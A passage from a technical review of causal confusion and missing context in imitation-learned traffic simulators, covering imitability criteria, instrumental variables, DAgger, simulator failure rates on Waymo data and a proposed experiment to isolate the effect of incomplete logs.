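When the policy was given its speed, the earlier images added little except a way to copy, and the success rate fell, though results for the image-only policy varied considerably between runs. Without the speed, the policy needed the earlier images to judge how fast it was moving, and they nearly tripled its success rate. It still copied to some extent, since giving more weight to moments when the expert's action changed raised the success rate from 25.7% to 36.8%.

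A sequence of images shows speed directly, but the grey car's history shows only that its driver reacted to something. If a developer removes the history from the traffic simulator, the clone no longer tends to treat its own braking as evidence of a mattress, but the 5.45% remains, spread over more rollouts.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis of the 2019 experiments. The confounder in de Haan and colleagues' diagram is the previous state and action, and it isn't hidden because the demonstrations contain both. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network capable of representing the expert, cloning would therefore learn the right policy even with the misleading feature in the network's input.

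On this account, the problem starts when small errors feed back into the policy's input, as in the earlier yellow-light example. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per decision on the recordings, the worst-case number of errors over $T$ decisions grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. Training on an expert's answers in the situations the policy reaches can reduce this to about $T\varepsilon$. For 16 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the two bounds are 2.56 and 0.16 errors.

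To support their view, Spencer and colleagues trained clones on seven standard control tasks with and without the previous action as an input. On the hill-climbing car, one of the 2019 tasks, adding it improved the score slightly, from −107.8 to −105.4. It made little difference on most other tasks. A simulated walking robot's score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but its results varied widely between runs. They also report that they got reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks. The harm from the extra input therefore depends partly on how well developers train the network, which would be unexpected if the problem were purely causal.

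The inertia results are harder to assess. Stalling became more common with more data, which a simple shortage of data wouldn't explain. But the additional hours contained few of the situations a stalled policy gets into, so they didn't provide the coverage that the covariate-shift argument requires. Expert labels for those situations should help. In Chuang and colleagues' dense-traffic test, 150,000 of them raised the number of successful drives from 34.1 to 42.7, but their own network reached 52.0 without any new labels. Feedback may explain how errors grow, but blocking a known shortcut was the more effective fix in this test.

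The two camps agree more than their terminology suggests. De Haan and colleagues themselves attribute causal confusion to a shift in the situations a policy meets, and Spencer and colleagues make an exception for causes that are truly unobserved. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Misleading feature beside a recorded cause | Feedback-driven covariate shift | Missing cause |
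|---|---|---|---|
| First decision in a simulation that starts from a logged scene | Usually right | Usually right | Already wrong too often |
| Remove the misleading feature | Driving improves | Driving improves if the policy's own actions changed that feature | Errors move elsewhere, but their average stays |
| Add more recordings of the same kind | Unreliable, since the feature still predicts the action | Helps if they cover the situations the policy reaches | Does not help |

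The first row is the clearest test. At the first decision the policy has not yet acted, so its own mistakes cannot have altered its input. If simulated cars brake on clear roads more often than real drivers would at that point, feedback cannot be the reason. To make this comparison, developers would need an estimate of how often real drivers brake on roads known to be clear, which an ordinary log doesn't provide. Excess braking that appears only later in the rollout would suggest feedback, though the policy could still have learned to treat its own slowing as a warning because the recordings left out a cause.

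Spencer and colleagues write that a hidden cause would show up as covariate shift, whereas Zhou and colleagues, in the work on missing data discussed earlier, treat it as a different problem. Both descriptions can be correct. To someone who sees the whole scene, only the frequency of mattresses has changed, but for a policy that sees only $x$, the right action for the same $x$ has changed.

The difference matters for the remedy that Spencer and colleagues propose. It runs the policy in a simulator and gives each recorded example the weight

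$$w(x)=\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(x)},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is how often the policy or the expert encounters the situation $x$. If apparently clear roads are equally common in the log and in the simulator, their weight is 1. The reweighted clone then brakes on them exactly as often as before.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers use the competing terms for different failures. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, studied a traffic simulator that normally moves every car in the scene. When they made the ego vehicle follow its recorded path, it stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind ran into it. The stopped car was in the simulator's input, so a missing cause probably doesn't explain the crash. They attribute such failures to training in which the model controls every car, and they call the resulting inputs out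 of distribution, a term used for covariate shift. Replaying the ego vehicle's path lowered their realism measure by more than 0.05 in 16.7% of 4,393 scenes.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still describe the problem in causal terms in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They add a small network to a large robot model and train it on an operator's corrections. They prove that if the small network receives the large model's planned action as input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's entire action from scratch, so they leave that input out. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, though this result reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the input. The cameras can capture what the operator reacts to, such as a misaligned plug, so the case resembles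 the brake light example more than the mattress example.

Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, whatever it is called, because each known instance has required its own fix or costly expert queries. When the data omits causes, Shao recommends a policy that recovers information about them from the history and guards against noise that affects both the expert's actions and what happens next. Whether such a policy can match the expert depends on how much of the missing information the history reveals.

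## When can a driver be imitated if the cause was not recorded?

A policy can sometimes match a driver even when the log omits something the driver reacted to. Whether it can depends on what else the missing cause influences. Researchers work this out with causal diagrams, in which each arrow points from a cause to something it directly affects.

The grey car's diagram needs four variables. $X$ is the recorded context, $U$ the hidden mattress, $A$ the driver's action and $Y$ the outcome, such as whether the car gets past safely and without needless delay. Five arrows connect them:

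$$X\to A,\qquad U\to A,\qquad X\to Y,\qquad U\to Y,\qquad A\to Y.$$

The driver reacts to the visible road $X$ and to the mattress $U$. The outcome $Y$ depends on both and on the driver's action $A$. The log contains $X$ and $A$ but not $U$, and nobody has scored $Y$.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call the driver's performance imitable if a learner can compute from the recorded data a policy that gives $Y$ the same distribution as the driver did. The policy must do this in every world that fits the diagram, however strong or weak each influence is. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the policy do at least as well as the driver. This weaker standard suits a planner, but a traffic simulator needs the stricter one because simulated drivers who outperform real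 ones would make the test too easy.

### A test for one decision

Two variables can be associated even if neither causes the other, because association passes along any open path in the diagram, whichever way the arrows point. In $A\leftarrow X\to Y$, for example, a wet road ($X$) makes drivers slow down ($A$) and also makes accidents ($Y$) more likely. Comparing only cases with the same $X$ blocks this path. If two arrows meet at a variable, the path is already blocked, and comparing only cases with the same value of that variable opens it.

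The test is called the π-backdoor criterion. It starts by erasing every arrow that leaves $A$. The performance is imitable if and only if some set $Z$ of recorded variables, all available before the action, blocks every path that still connects $A$ and $Y$. Behaviour cloning then works, provided that the policy uses only the variables in $Z$:

$$\pi(a\mid z)=p(a\mid z).$$

In the grey car's diagram, erasing $A\to Y$ leaves two paths between $A$ and $Y$. Taking $X$ into account blocks $A\leftarrow X\to Y$, but nothing in the log blocks $A\leftarrow U\to Y$, so the driver's performance cannot be imitated.

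If $U$ has no arrow to $Y$, a clone can match the driver's outcomes without observing $U$, because $U$ doesn't affect which action is right. In the earlier worked example, drivers braked on 1% of clear roads, perhaps because they were looking for an address. The address affects whether the driver brakes, but not whether braking there is safe. A clone that brakes at random equally often therefore gets the same outcomes.

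Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with drone recordings of a motorway, which don't show tail lights. The driver of the following car reacts to the tail light of the car in front and always chooses correctly, for an average reward of 1. In their model, the recorded speeds and positions don't indicate whether the light is on. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies perfectly is therefore right only half the time, for an average reward of 0.5.

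Giving the policy more information can make it worse. In a second version of the motorway example, the tail light no longer affects the outcome directly, and the data also include the braking of a car on the left. That car brakes because of the tail light or the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. Because the left car's braking has both causes, a policy that uses it opens a path between action and outcome in the causal diagram. The policy's distribution of outcomes was 0.0018 away from the expert's when it ignored the left car's braking and 0.2937 away when it used it.

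*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the same problem for a robot in a maze. Wind disturbs both the robot and its compass, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations. A policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls once the wind changes.

### The horn that the data lack

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* gives the example of a driver who hears a horn. Three variables describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them equal 1, an artificial rule that makes every variable matter. The driver acts exactly when the horn sounds, which is always the right choice, so the average reward is 1.

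The data contain no sound. If the cameras cover all three directions, the learner can work out whether the horn sounded by counting the ones, and it then matches the driver perfectly. If the car has no side camera, the third variable is equally likely to be zero or one given what the learner can see, and every policy earns 0.5.

The learner therefore doesn't need the sound if the data contain the circumstances that made someone honk. Driving logs often contain them, for instance when a car drifts into another's lane. But if the other driver honked at a cyclist whom the logging vehicle's sensors missed, the cyclist affects both the action and the outcome, and the case is the same as the mattress case.

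### Several decisions in a row

A simulated driver makes 16 decisions in 8 seconds, and checking each one separately is not enough to show that the driver can be imitated. The horn paper gives an example with two hidden coin tosses, $U_1$ and $U_2$, each 0 or 1. The expert's first action copies $U_1$. A recorded signal then shows whether the two tosses differed, and the expert's second action copies that signal. The outcome is good if the two actions and $U_2$ include an even number of ones, which is always true for the expert. The learner can't see $U_1$ and has to guess the first action, but the signal still depends on the real $U_1$, so the outcome is good only half the time. An older backdoor test for sequences wrongly accepts this case as imitable.

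The corrected test, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, works from the last action to the first. It checks each action in a diagram where the learner has taken over all later actions. An action passes if recorded variables block its remaining paths to the outcome, or if the later actions make it irrelevant to the outcome. A sequence can be imitated if and only if suitable sets of variables exist for all its actions.

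Because of the second condition, a later action can correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a simulated car slows for no reason, and half a second later its input includes the whole road ahead. The slowing may do no harm if the car's next decision depends only on the road, but the mistake carries over if that decision also depends on the car's own slowing. A later decision also can't correct the mistake if the car behind has already hit the simulated car.

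A structure can fail the test and still produce only a small error. The researchers drew 10,000 random models with a structure that fails, and the average gap between clone and expert was 0.19%, compared with about 0.04% from sampling error alone in structures that pass. The rewards of 0.5 come from models built to expose the missing information. The loss for a real driving policy has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the diagram.

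The recorded frequencies can also make imitation possible in some cases that fail. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. If they can calculate how each policy would affect the surrogate, they choose a policy that reproduces the surrogate's recorded distribution. The grey car's log has no obvious surrogate, since it doesn't show whether the car stopped short of the mattress.

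### Causes that matter only in some situations

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit that the data omit. In heavy traffic the limit makes no difference, because the driver can only keep pace with the other cars. The arrow from the limit to the driver's speed in the causal graph then disappears, and a clone can match the driver. This is a context-specific independence, which means that two variables are unrelated in some situations but not in others.

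The criterion then has to hold in every situation separately. It can do so even when it fails for the general diagram, because a path is open only if all its arrows are present at once. For the grey car, the general diagram contains the open path $A\leftarrow U\to Y$. This path is absent in a slow queue, where drivers respond only to the car in front and $U\to A$ disappears. It is also absent on a stretch that the sensors have fully covered, where there is no hidden obstacle and $U$ has no influence. The path remains open on a fast road with a poor view, so the log as a whole fails the criterion. A developer could train only on situations that pass, but the policy would then have no examples for the others.

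Jamshidi and colleagues tested random diagrams and found that a few such independences, involving three variables, could markedly raise the share of imitable cases. They also proved that deciding whether a case is imitable is NP-hard, and the number of situations to check can grow exponentially.

Their guarantee holds only if nothing outside the set of variables that define the situations influences those variables, and driving may violate this. For example, a hidden mattress can cause a queue, so heavy traffic wouldn't meet the condition. The separate checks would still be necessary, but passing them would no longer prove that imitation is possible.

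### Causes that the driver did not see either

So far the driver has seen the missing cause. Other hidden factors change what a driver does without the driver taking them into account. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both in one equation:

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t^{o})+u_t^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the recorded state, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t^{o}$ is a hidden factor that the expert saw, and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ is a disturbance that the expert did not see. The mattress belongs in $u_t^{o}$ and a gust of wind in $u_t^{\varepsilon}$. The policy should infer what it can about the mattress, but it should not learn the effect of the gust as if the driver had intended it.

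A disturbance that lasts for more than one step misleads behaviour cloning. Take an invented example in which $s_t$ is a car's distance from the lane centre and each action shifts the car sideways, so $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$. The driver corrects half the distance at each step, while independent gusts of equal average strength each push the car for two steps:

$$a_t=-0.5\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1}.$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ has pushed the car to one side and is still pushing it that way. In the log, cars therefore return to the centre more slowly than their drivers intended. A clone fitted to unlimited data would correct only a quarter of the distance at each step.

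An instrumental variable can remove this error. It must be related to the current state, unrelated to the disturbance, and able to affect the action only through the current state. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, use the previous state, which the gust $u_{t-1}$ had not yet affected. In the example, the estimate compares how strongly the current action and the current position each vary with the previous position:

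$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{t-1}a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[s_{t-1}s_t]}=\frac{-1.5}{3}=-0.5.$$

This recovers the driver's rule. But if each gust lasts three steps instead of two, the previous position already reflects part of the gust, and the estimate becomes −0.34. Using the position from one step earlier restores the estimate to −0.5.

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a simulated control task. Their driving example is a distraction that lasts through several encounters with other traffic. They propose a statistical test that selects a suitable earlier state, but in a linear model with normally distributed noise even unsuitable states pass it. Shao and colleagues say that it is generally impossible to verify from the data how long a disturbance lasts. A much earlier state is safer but gives less information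 about the current one. In their airline pricing simulation, a gap of 20 steps removed most of their method's advantage over one that ignores what the expert saw.

These methods also assume that the disturbance adds to the intended action. That may be reasonable for wind or tracking errors, but a mattress doesn't add a fixed amount of braking. It stays on the road for the whole scene, so the grey car's earlier speeds already reflect it and cannot serve as instruments.

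For factors that the expert saw, Shao and colleagues rely on the history instead. Under their assumptions, the shortfall in total reward over $T$ decisions is at most

$$T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta).$$

The first term combines the remaining training error $\varepsilon$ with the weakness of the instrument $\nu$ and a constant $c$ that depends on the noise. The second term, $\delta$, is an upper bound on how much of what the expert saw remains unknown even given the full history. Better training reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

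### Contexts that become clear over time

In some tasks, the history eventually reveals all the missing information. For example, a planner driving uphill towards the mattress can't see it until the top of the hill. No policy can match a well-informed driver from the start of such a task, but a good one may catch up.

Swamy and colleagues prove that when the context is hidden from the learner, the way to eventually match the expert is to train on the learner's own trajectories. In DAgger, a well-known method of this kind, the policy acts and an expert who sees the full context gives the correct action at each moment. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, given a history that the policy itself produced.

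The braking example shows why this helps. After braking once by chance, the log-trained clone brakes again with probability 74%, because a driver who has just braked has usually seen something. When the clone itself drives, it is equally likely to brake with and without an obstacle. If 5% of the training roads still have a hidden obstacle, the expert answers "brake" 5.45% of the time whether or not the clone has just braked, so the jump to 74% disappears. The 5.45% falls to the correct 1% only if the policy practises on clear roads and the expert's answers reflect that they are clear.

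The theorem bounds the average shortfall per step in very long tasks. For training on the learner's own trajectories, the bound is the error that remains late in the task multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake. For training on logs, it is the sum of all errors, including early ones, and in some tasks a log-trained policy does this badly. In the game with five levers described earlier, the policy that treated its own actions correctly matched the expert wherever the feedback was at all informative. On two simulated running robots with a hidden target speed, five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse but did not make DAgger worse.

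Ortega and colleagues reached a similar result for sequence models, the family that includes language models and token-based traffic simulators. They call the error in the prize-and-frog game self-delusion. In one run of the lever game, a deluded model won 5 of 20 rounds, while a model that did not treat its own choices as evidence won 12. Luck matters in a game this short, and in another run the deluded model happened to settle on the right lever.

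Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, also needs an expert who can answer during training, and they explain why a recording cannot replace the expert. If the driver braked but the policy drives on, the rest of the recording no longer fits what the policy did. Switching to a recording in which the driver drove on doesn't help, since that driver may have faced an empty road. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021 they described learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden causes. They expect little self-delusion where the observations already reveal the context.

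### Do driving logs meet the conditions?

| Approach | What it requires | Position with driving logs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor criteria | A correct causal diagram, including hidden causes | Developers would have to guess what the sensors missed |
| Context-specific independence | Situations in which the hidden cause has no influence | Fully visible roads may qualify; queues may not |
| Instrumental variables | Additive disturbances of limited duration | Plausible for wind, not for a stationary obstacle |
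| The learner's own trajectories, with expert answers | An expert who can respond to new situations | The recorded drivers are unavailable |

The horn paper lists having to supply a diagram as a main limitation of its method. Long tasks remain hard even with a correct diagram. For tasks with a thousand or more steps, Tagor and colleagues found the full sequential criterion impractical and replaced it with a fixed window of recent steps. The window is correct only if influences fade within it and the causal structure stays the same over time. Behaviour cloning with the right variables reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, but 71.2% in a larger one and 30.8% with a simulated humanoid, because small errors accumulated. Tagor and colleagues' algorithms, which also practise in the environment, averaged 90%. These were simulated tasks with known diagrams, so the results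 don't show how well the approach would work when developers have to guess the diagram.

Some methods run the learner's policy and, without asking an expert, adjust it until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. In the theory of Swamy and colleagues, these runs take place in an environment where the hidden context still affects what happens. A simulation rebuilt from the grey car's log has no mattress, so the policy cannot learn from it why the driver braked.

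The guarantees for contexts that become clear apply in the long run, but a rollout ends after 16 decisions. They also assume that the context stays fixed. A traffic light that changes during the scene may affect only a few recorded actions, which leaves the policy little evidence of the light's state.

The missing information also differs from scene to scene. One log omits a mattress, another omits the state of a traffic light, and a third records everything that mattered. A single diagram for all of them has to treat the mattress and the light as hidden in every scene, so it fails the test. With separate diagrams, the complete scenes would pass, but a developer would need to know which scenes are complete.

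The definition of "imitable" compares the learner and the driver in the same world, where hidden obstacles are as common as in the recordings. A complete simulated scene has no hidden obstacles, so even a policy that passed the test could behave wrongly there.

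## What goes wrong when a log-trained simulator runs with the whole scene?

Wang and colleagues argue that incomplete logs cause vehicles in current traffic simulators to stop needlessly, collide and break traffic rules. They call the underlying problem a local-to-global mismatch, because a simulator learns from one vehicle's limited view but runs with the whole scene. They also introduce CRAFT, a method that checks a simulator's candidate actions as the simulation runs.

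### A stop with nothing ahead

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scene from the Waymo dataset in which a leading vehicle slows down. They think it was probably reacting to a waiting vehicle or another obstruction further along the road, which the log doesn't fully show. The leading vehicle's track ends after about 4 seconds, so the log doesn't show whether it stopped, turned off or drove on.

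CAT-K, the simulator from *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, has an extra round of training on its own rollouts. When it ran from the start of the scene, the simulated vehicle slowed down like the recorded one, but then kept slowing and stopped in the middle of the road with no vehicle in front of it. When CRAFT guided the simulator, the same vehicle continued at a nearly constant speed.

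The version that stopped got the higher realism score, 0.6120 against 0.5103. The score is higher when rollouts make the recording look more probable, and rollouts in which the vehicle slows do this because the recorded vehicle slowed down. The stop may have lowered CAT-K's score very little. Montali and colleagues explain that the score averages each measurement only over the time steps at which the log has a valid track. This vehicle's track ended about halfway through the 8 seconds, and after that there was nothing to compare its movement with.

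A gap of 0.10 is large by the standards of the 2023 version of the challenge, although Wang and colleagues used the 2025 version. In 2023, rollouts that copied the recorded future exactly averaged 0.722 instead of 1, because the score pools the time steps of a rollout and doesn't match them one by one.

This is a single scene, chosen to make a point, and its explanation is a guess about why the driver slowed down. The driver may have been about to park or turn into a driveway. In that case there was no hidden obstruction, and a simulator that slows down there in some rollouts is behaving realistically. CAT-K may also have continued slowing only because the slowing had already begun, which is the copycat habit described earlier and doesn't require a hidden obstruction.

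### How often simulators fail

Wang and colleagues measured failures on about 880 scenes, a random 2% of Waymo's validation scenes. They counted only moving road users because the boxes around stationary vehicles are noisy and sometimes overlap from the start. For comparison, they ran the same checks on the recorded tracks, which they call log replay. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one event of each kind.

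| | Collision | Vehicle leaves the road | Signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 15.5% | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| GUMP | 36.3% | 26.9% | 32.7% |

SMART is trained only by behavior cloning on the logs, while R1Sim adds training with rewards. GUMP is an older generative model with a different design. None of them used CRAFT in this test.

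CAT-K produced collisions in three times as many scenes as log replay. The gap is wider among individual moving road users, of whom 3.41% collided in CAT-K's rollouts and 0.56% in the logs. Small differences between SMART, CAT-K and R1Sim mean little, because a collision rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points if each of the 880 scenes counts once.

The table has no column for unexplained stops, the failure in the case study. The best figure for them comes from a second set of CAT-K rollouts, which Wang and colleagues made to train CRAFT. They started from 15,000 scenes, ran each one 32 times and used software to check every road user at every step against a list of rules. In the training part of this set, the software flagged 13.42% of the steps. Abnormal stops accounted for 27.1% of the flagged steps, second to collisions at 38.2%. Abnormal stops were therefore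 about 3.6% of all the steps checked.

A stop counts as abnormal if a vehicle brakes from normal driving to a standstill with no vehicle blocking its way, no red light and no sharp turn ahead. The definition makes no exception for stopping at a stop sign, yielding to a pedestrian on a crosswalk or waiting for a gap in crossing traffic, so some of the flagged stops may be good driving.

### Why recorded drivers also break the rules

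Real drivers don't violate traffic signals in a fifth of all 9-second scenes. Much of the 20.7% must come from how Wang and colleagues counted violations and from the data they used.

They count a violation when a vehicle runs a red light, but also when it stands still on the approach to a junction while its direction has a green light. The second rule is meant to catch simulated cars that fail to set off, but it can also flag an ordinary driver at the back of a queue who is waiting for the cars in front to move. Waymo's evaluator counts only red-light running, and on that measure CAT-K's rate is 3.5%. That figure is a share of road users, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36.5%, which is a share of scenes. The check for leaving the road is also strict, because it counts a violation if even one corner of a vehicle's box crosses the road edge.

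Faulty labels add more false violations. In one scene that Yan and colleagues examined, several cars cross the stop line at speed while the dataset lists their light as red. The 15.7% rate of apparent red-light running mentioned earlier is a share of the scenes with signals, about 68% of the dataset, so it corresponds to nearly 11% of all scenes, or about 2% after correction. If Wang and colleagues used the original signal states, wrong labels could explain around 9 of the 20.7 percentage points. They would also inflate the simulators' rates, since a simulated car moving with the surrounding traffic would cross the same false red light.

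Recorded collisions have a similar explanation. They appear in 5.2% of the short recordings, which would be an extraordinarily high rate for real crashes. In most cases, the software probably placed the boxes slightly wrong, making them overlap.

The remaining cases may include drivers who had a good reason that the log omits. A driver might wait at a green light for an ambulance, or because traffic has blocked the far side of the junction. If the log contains neither the ambulance nor the blockage, the check finds a car standing at green for no apparent reason. A simulator would learn the wrong lesson from such examples, but nobody has counted them.

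### What the gap between simulator and log can show

Missing context alone does not explain why CAT-K produces more violations than log replay. A perfect clone would stop without a visible cause as often as the recorded drivers did, so a check based only on the visible scene would flag the clone and the log equally often. Missing causes could directly explain the violations that the simulator and the log have in common, but the excess needs a further cause, such as errors in the model, the way the program samples actions, or feedback from the simulator's own mistakes.

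Missing causes and unfamiliar situations can combine to produce collisions that log replay doesn't contain. For example, if a simulated car stops in the middle of the road for an unrecorded reason, the cars behind it face a situation they rarely met in training, and one of them may hit it.

Part of the excess may also arise because road users can spend longer in the simulation than in the log. Every road user present at the start of a simulation stays in it for the full 8 seconds, whereas a recorded track can end early. In the case study, the leading vehicle appears for about 4 seconds in the log and 8 in the simulation, so it has about twice as long to do something wrong.

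A more useful comparison would apply the definition of an abnormal stop to the logs. If recorded cars make such stops about as often as simulated ones, the simulator may be reproducing behavior it learned from incomplete records. If simulated cars stop far more often, most of those stops have another cause. Wang and colleagues report log-replay rates for collisions, road departures and signal violations, but not for abnormal stops.

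### Other explanations for the failures

Covariate shift is the obvious alternative explanation for CAT-K's abnormal behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that this behaviour becomes more frequent as a rollout goes on, as it would if errors were accumulating. They also describe a simulated vehicle that starts in an unusual state of motion and drifts into the oncoming lane because CAT-K fails to recover, which can be explained without a hidden obstacle. But missing context could also make failures more frequent over time, because a simulator that treats its own braking as a sign of an obstacle would get worse as the rollout went on.

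How the program picks actions also matters. At each step, CAT-K draws from only the most probable movement tokens, normally the top 32. Wang and colleagues varied this number without changing the trained network.

| Tokens to draw from | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a signal violation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.9% | 36.1% |
| 32 | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 19.4% | 36.8% |

The network is the same in all three rows, so the rise in collisions comes from sampling unlikely movements. In another test, generating 64 rollouts per scene and keeping the 32 that did best on the rule checks reduced collisions to 12.8%, so CAT-K could produce safer futures but didn't sample them reliably. Sampling can't explain all the collisions, because they stay far above the log's 5.2% even with 16 tokens. Signal violations hardly change, so they must come from what the network learned, the signal labels or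 the strict definition of a violation.

Some failures involve movements that are rare in the data. The vocabulary has few tokens for tight curves, so in a sharp turn CAT-K may pick a wrong one and leave the road or enter the wrong lane. Wang and colleagues also show a car that stops for no apparent reason while crossing a T-junction. Four seconds into the rollout, the tokens for completing the turn weren't among the 32 most probable, which left only poor options, and the car slowed down. The needless stop looks like the one in the case study, but its immediate cause here is that the list of candidates lacks the right movement. The network may have given that movement a low probability because the turn is rare, or because drivers in similar recordings had stopped for something the log omits, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

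The collisions may also result from how the logs were processed. Zhang and colleagues found that abrupt braking is rarer in Waymo's tracks than in their own helicopter footage, possibly because of offline smoothing. A simulator trained on few emergency stops may brake too gently when the car in front stops, even if its input includes every relevant object.

The training examples come from within 100 m of the ego vehicle, but the failure rates cover every moving road user in the scene. These rates may therefore include drivers in positions for which the model had no training examples.

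### Three simulators with similar rates

SMART, CAT-K and R1Sim had almost the same collision rate, between 15.1% and 15.7%, despite their different training. Wang and colleagues say additional training brought limited gains because these methods remain tied to logged demonstrations. CAT-K is trained on its own rollouts, which should help it recover from its mistakes, yet it collided no less often than SMART in this test. This result counts against the simplest form of the covariate-shift explanation.

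The three models have much more in common than their data, though. All of them choose movements from a vocabulary of tokens, and in this test all drew from the most probable candidates. The same checks, with the same false alarms, apply to each. Any of these similarities could explain why their rates are close. GUMP, which has a different design, had collisions in more than twice as many scenes and signal violations in somewhat fewer, so the model's design has a large effect.

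How closely the simulators agree also depends on the measure. Under Waymo's evaluator, CAT-K had a lower collision rate than SMART (4.7% against 5.5%), and R1Sim left the road in fewer scenes than either, so additional training did improve some results. More importantly, every simulator in the comparison learned from incomplete logs. Their similar results are consistent with a shared flaw in those logs, but there is no simulator trained on complete records to compare them with.

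In AutoWorld, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that simulators trained on tracks alone did worse in scenes where more was hidden from the recording car. They sorted existing scenes into groups with similar densities of road users and left the training data unchanged. Streets where more is hidden may also differ in other ways, such as layout, which could explain some of the drop in performance.

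### An experiment that would isolate the cause

To measure the effect of missing context, researchers would have to change only the context. A recording from drones or roadside cameras makes this possible because it covers most of a street at once.

1. Choose one vehicle in each recorded scene to play the part of the logging vehicle.
2. Make a second copy of the scene and delete from it whatever that vehicle could not have seen.
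3. Train the same simulator from scratch on each version, several times with different random seeds.
4. Run all the trained models in complete scenes that neither version included, and compare how often cars brake or stop on clear roads.

The second and third steps would need care for the result to be meaningful. Deleting a hidden van removes a possible cause of other drivers' braking, but it also removes the van driver's own actions from the training data. Both models should therefore learn only from the actions of drivers visible in the reduced version. The researchers should also imitate Waymo's offline labelling, which can sometimes continue a vehicle's track through a short gap in visibility. Deleting every vehicle the moment it passes out of sight would exaggerate how much information is lost.

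A third version of the data, with the same number of objects deleted at random, would be useful. If the model trained on it stops as often as the one trained on the vehicle's view, the amount of missing information matters more than where the gaps are.

The first decision of each rollout is again worth analysing separately, because feedback can't cause an error there. If missing context contributes to the unnecessary stops, the model trained on the reduced version should already brake too often at that decision. If the two models stop equally often on clear roads throughout the rollout, covariate shift, sampling or rare manoeuvres would better explain the stops that Wang and colleagues observed.

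No published study appears to have run a log-trained simulator with the whole scene, although several have carried out parts of this experiment. The closest is *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds scenes from roadside recordings of junctions to test planners in closed loop. In one test, it removed the road users that didn't appear in the ego vehicle's camera images. Two planners then scored slightly higher, one rising from 62.29 to 64.17, while a third fell from 48.47 to 46.66. The paper concludes that the incomplete scenes are easier because they contain fewer interactions. It didn't retrain the planners, so the test doesn't show what a policy learns from an incomplete record.

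Studies of motion prediction have hidden objects in a similar way. *RMP* (2023) trained a predictor on overhead recordings without occlusion and tested it on scenes that left out whatever a randomly chosen vehicle couldn't see. The reverse happens in traffic simulation, where a model trained on one vehicle's view runs with the whole scene. *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios* (2021) describes a comparable test on motorway recordings, in which a simulated observer sees only vehicles that are within 50 m along the road and not hidden behind another vehicle.

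*Scene Informer* (2023) describes the deletion step in more detail. It traces lines of sight from the ego vehicle in a top-down view of the scene, and distinguishes between a full view, a view of only the visible road users, and a mixture in which some hidden ones remain. It places a real automated car between the first two, because the car's tracking software can follow objects through a brief occlusion. But its scenes come from the Waymo dataset, so even the full view lacks anything the recording car missed.

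Incomplete training data can be an advantage for a predictor that will run in a real car. *Attentional-GCNN* (2020) recommends training pedestrian predictors only on what a vehicle could observe. The recorded pedestrians were still reacting to people the vehicle couldn't see, so the predictor should learn to be suitably uncertain about a pedestrian who may be avoiding someone out of view. This reasoning doesn't apply to a complete simulated scene, where nobody is out of view, but it implies that the ranking of the two models in the proposed experiment should reverse on a real road.

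Suitable recordings and software already exist. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues trained SMART on recordings from cameras along Interstate 24 in Nashville in *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (2025). Their work also shows why a roadside recording is only nearly complete. Wind and heat shift the cameras, glare or debris can block the view, and the tracking software sometimes splits a track in two or confuses one vehicle with another. Some cars appear slightly outside their lanes because the map and the tracks don't line up. A simulator could learn strange behaviour from any of these errors, so researchers would have to make both versions from the same recording and leave the same noise in each. Comparing a model trained on roadside data with one trained on Waymo's logs would mix the effect of missing context with differences in the cameras, roads and drivers.

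## What happens when the human and the policy see different things?

A planner on a real road has to deal with hazards even when it cannot see them. It usually has less information than the driver it imitates, whereas a policy in a complete simulated scene has more information than its training data contained.

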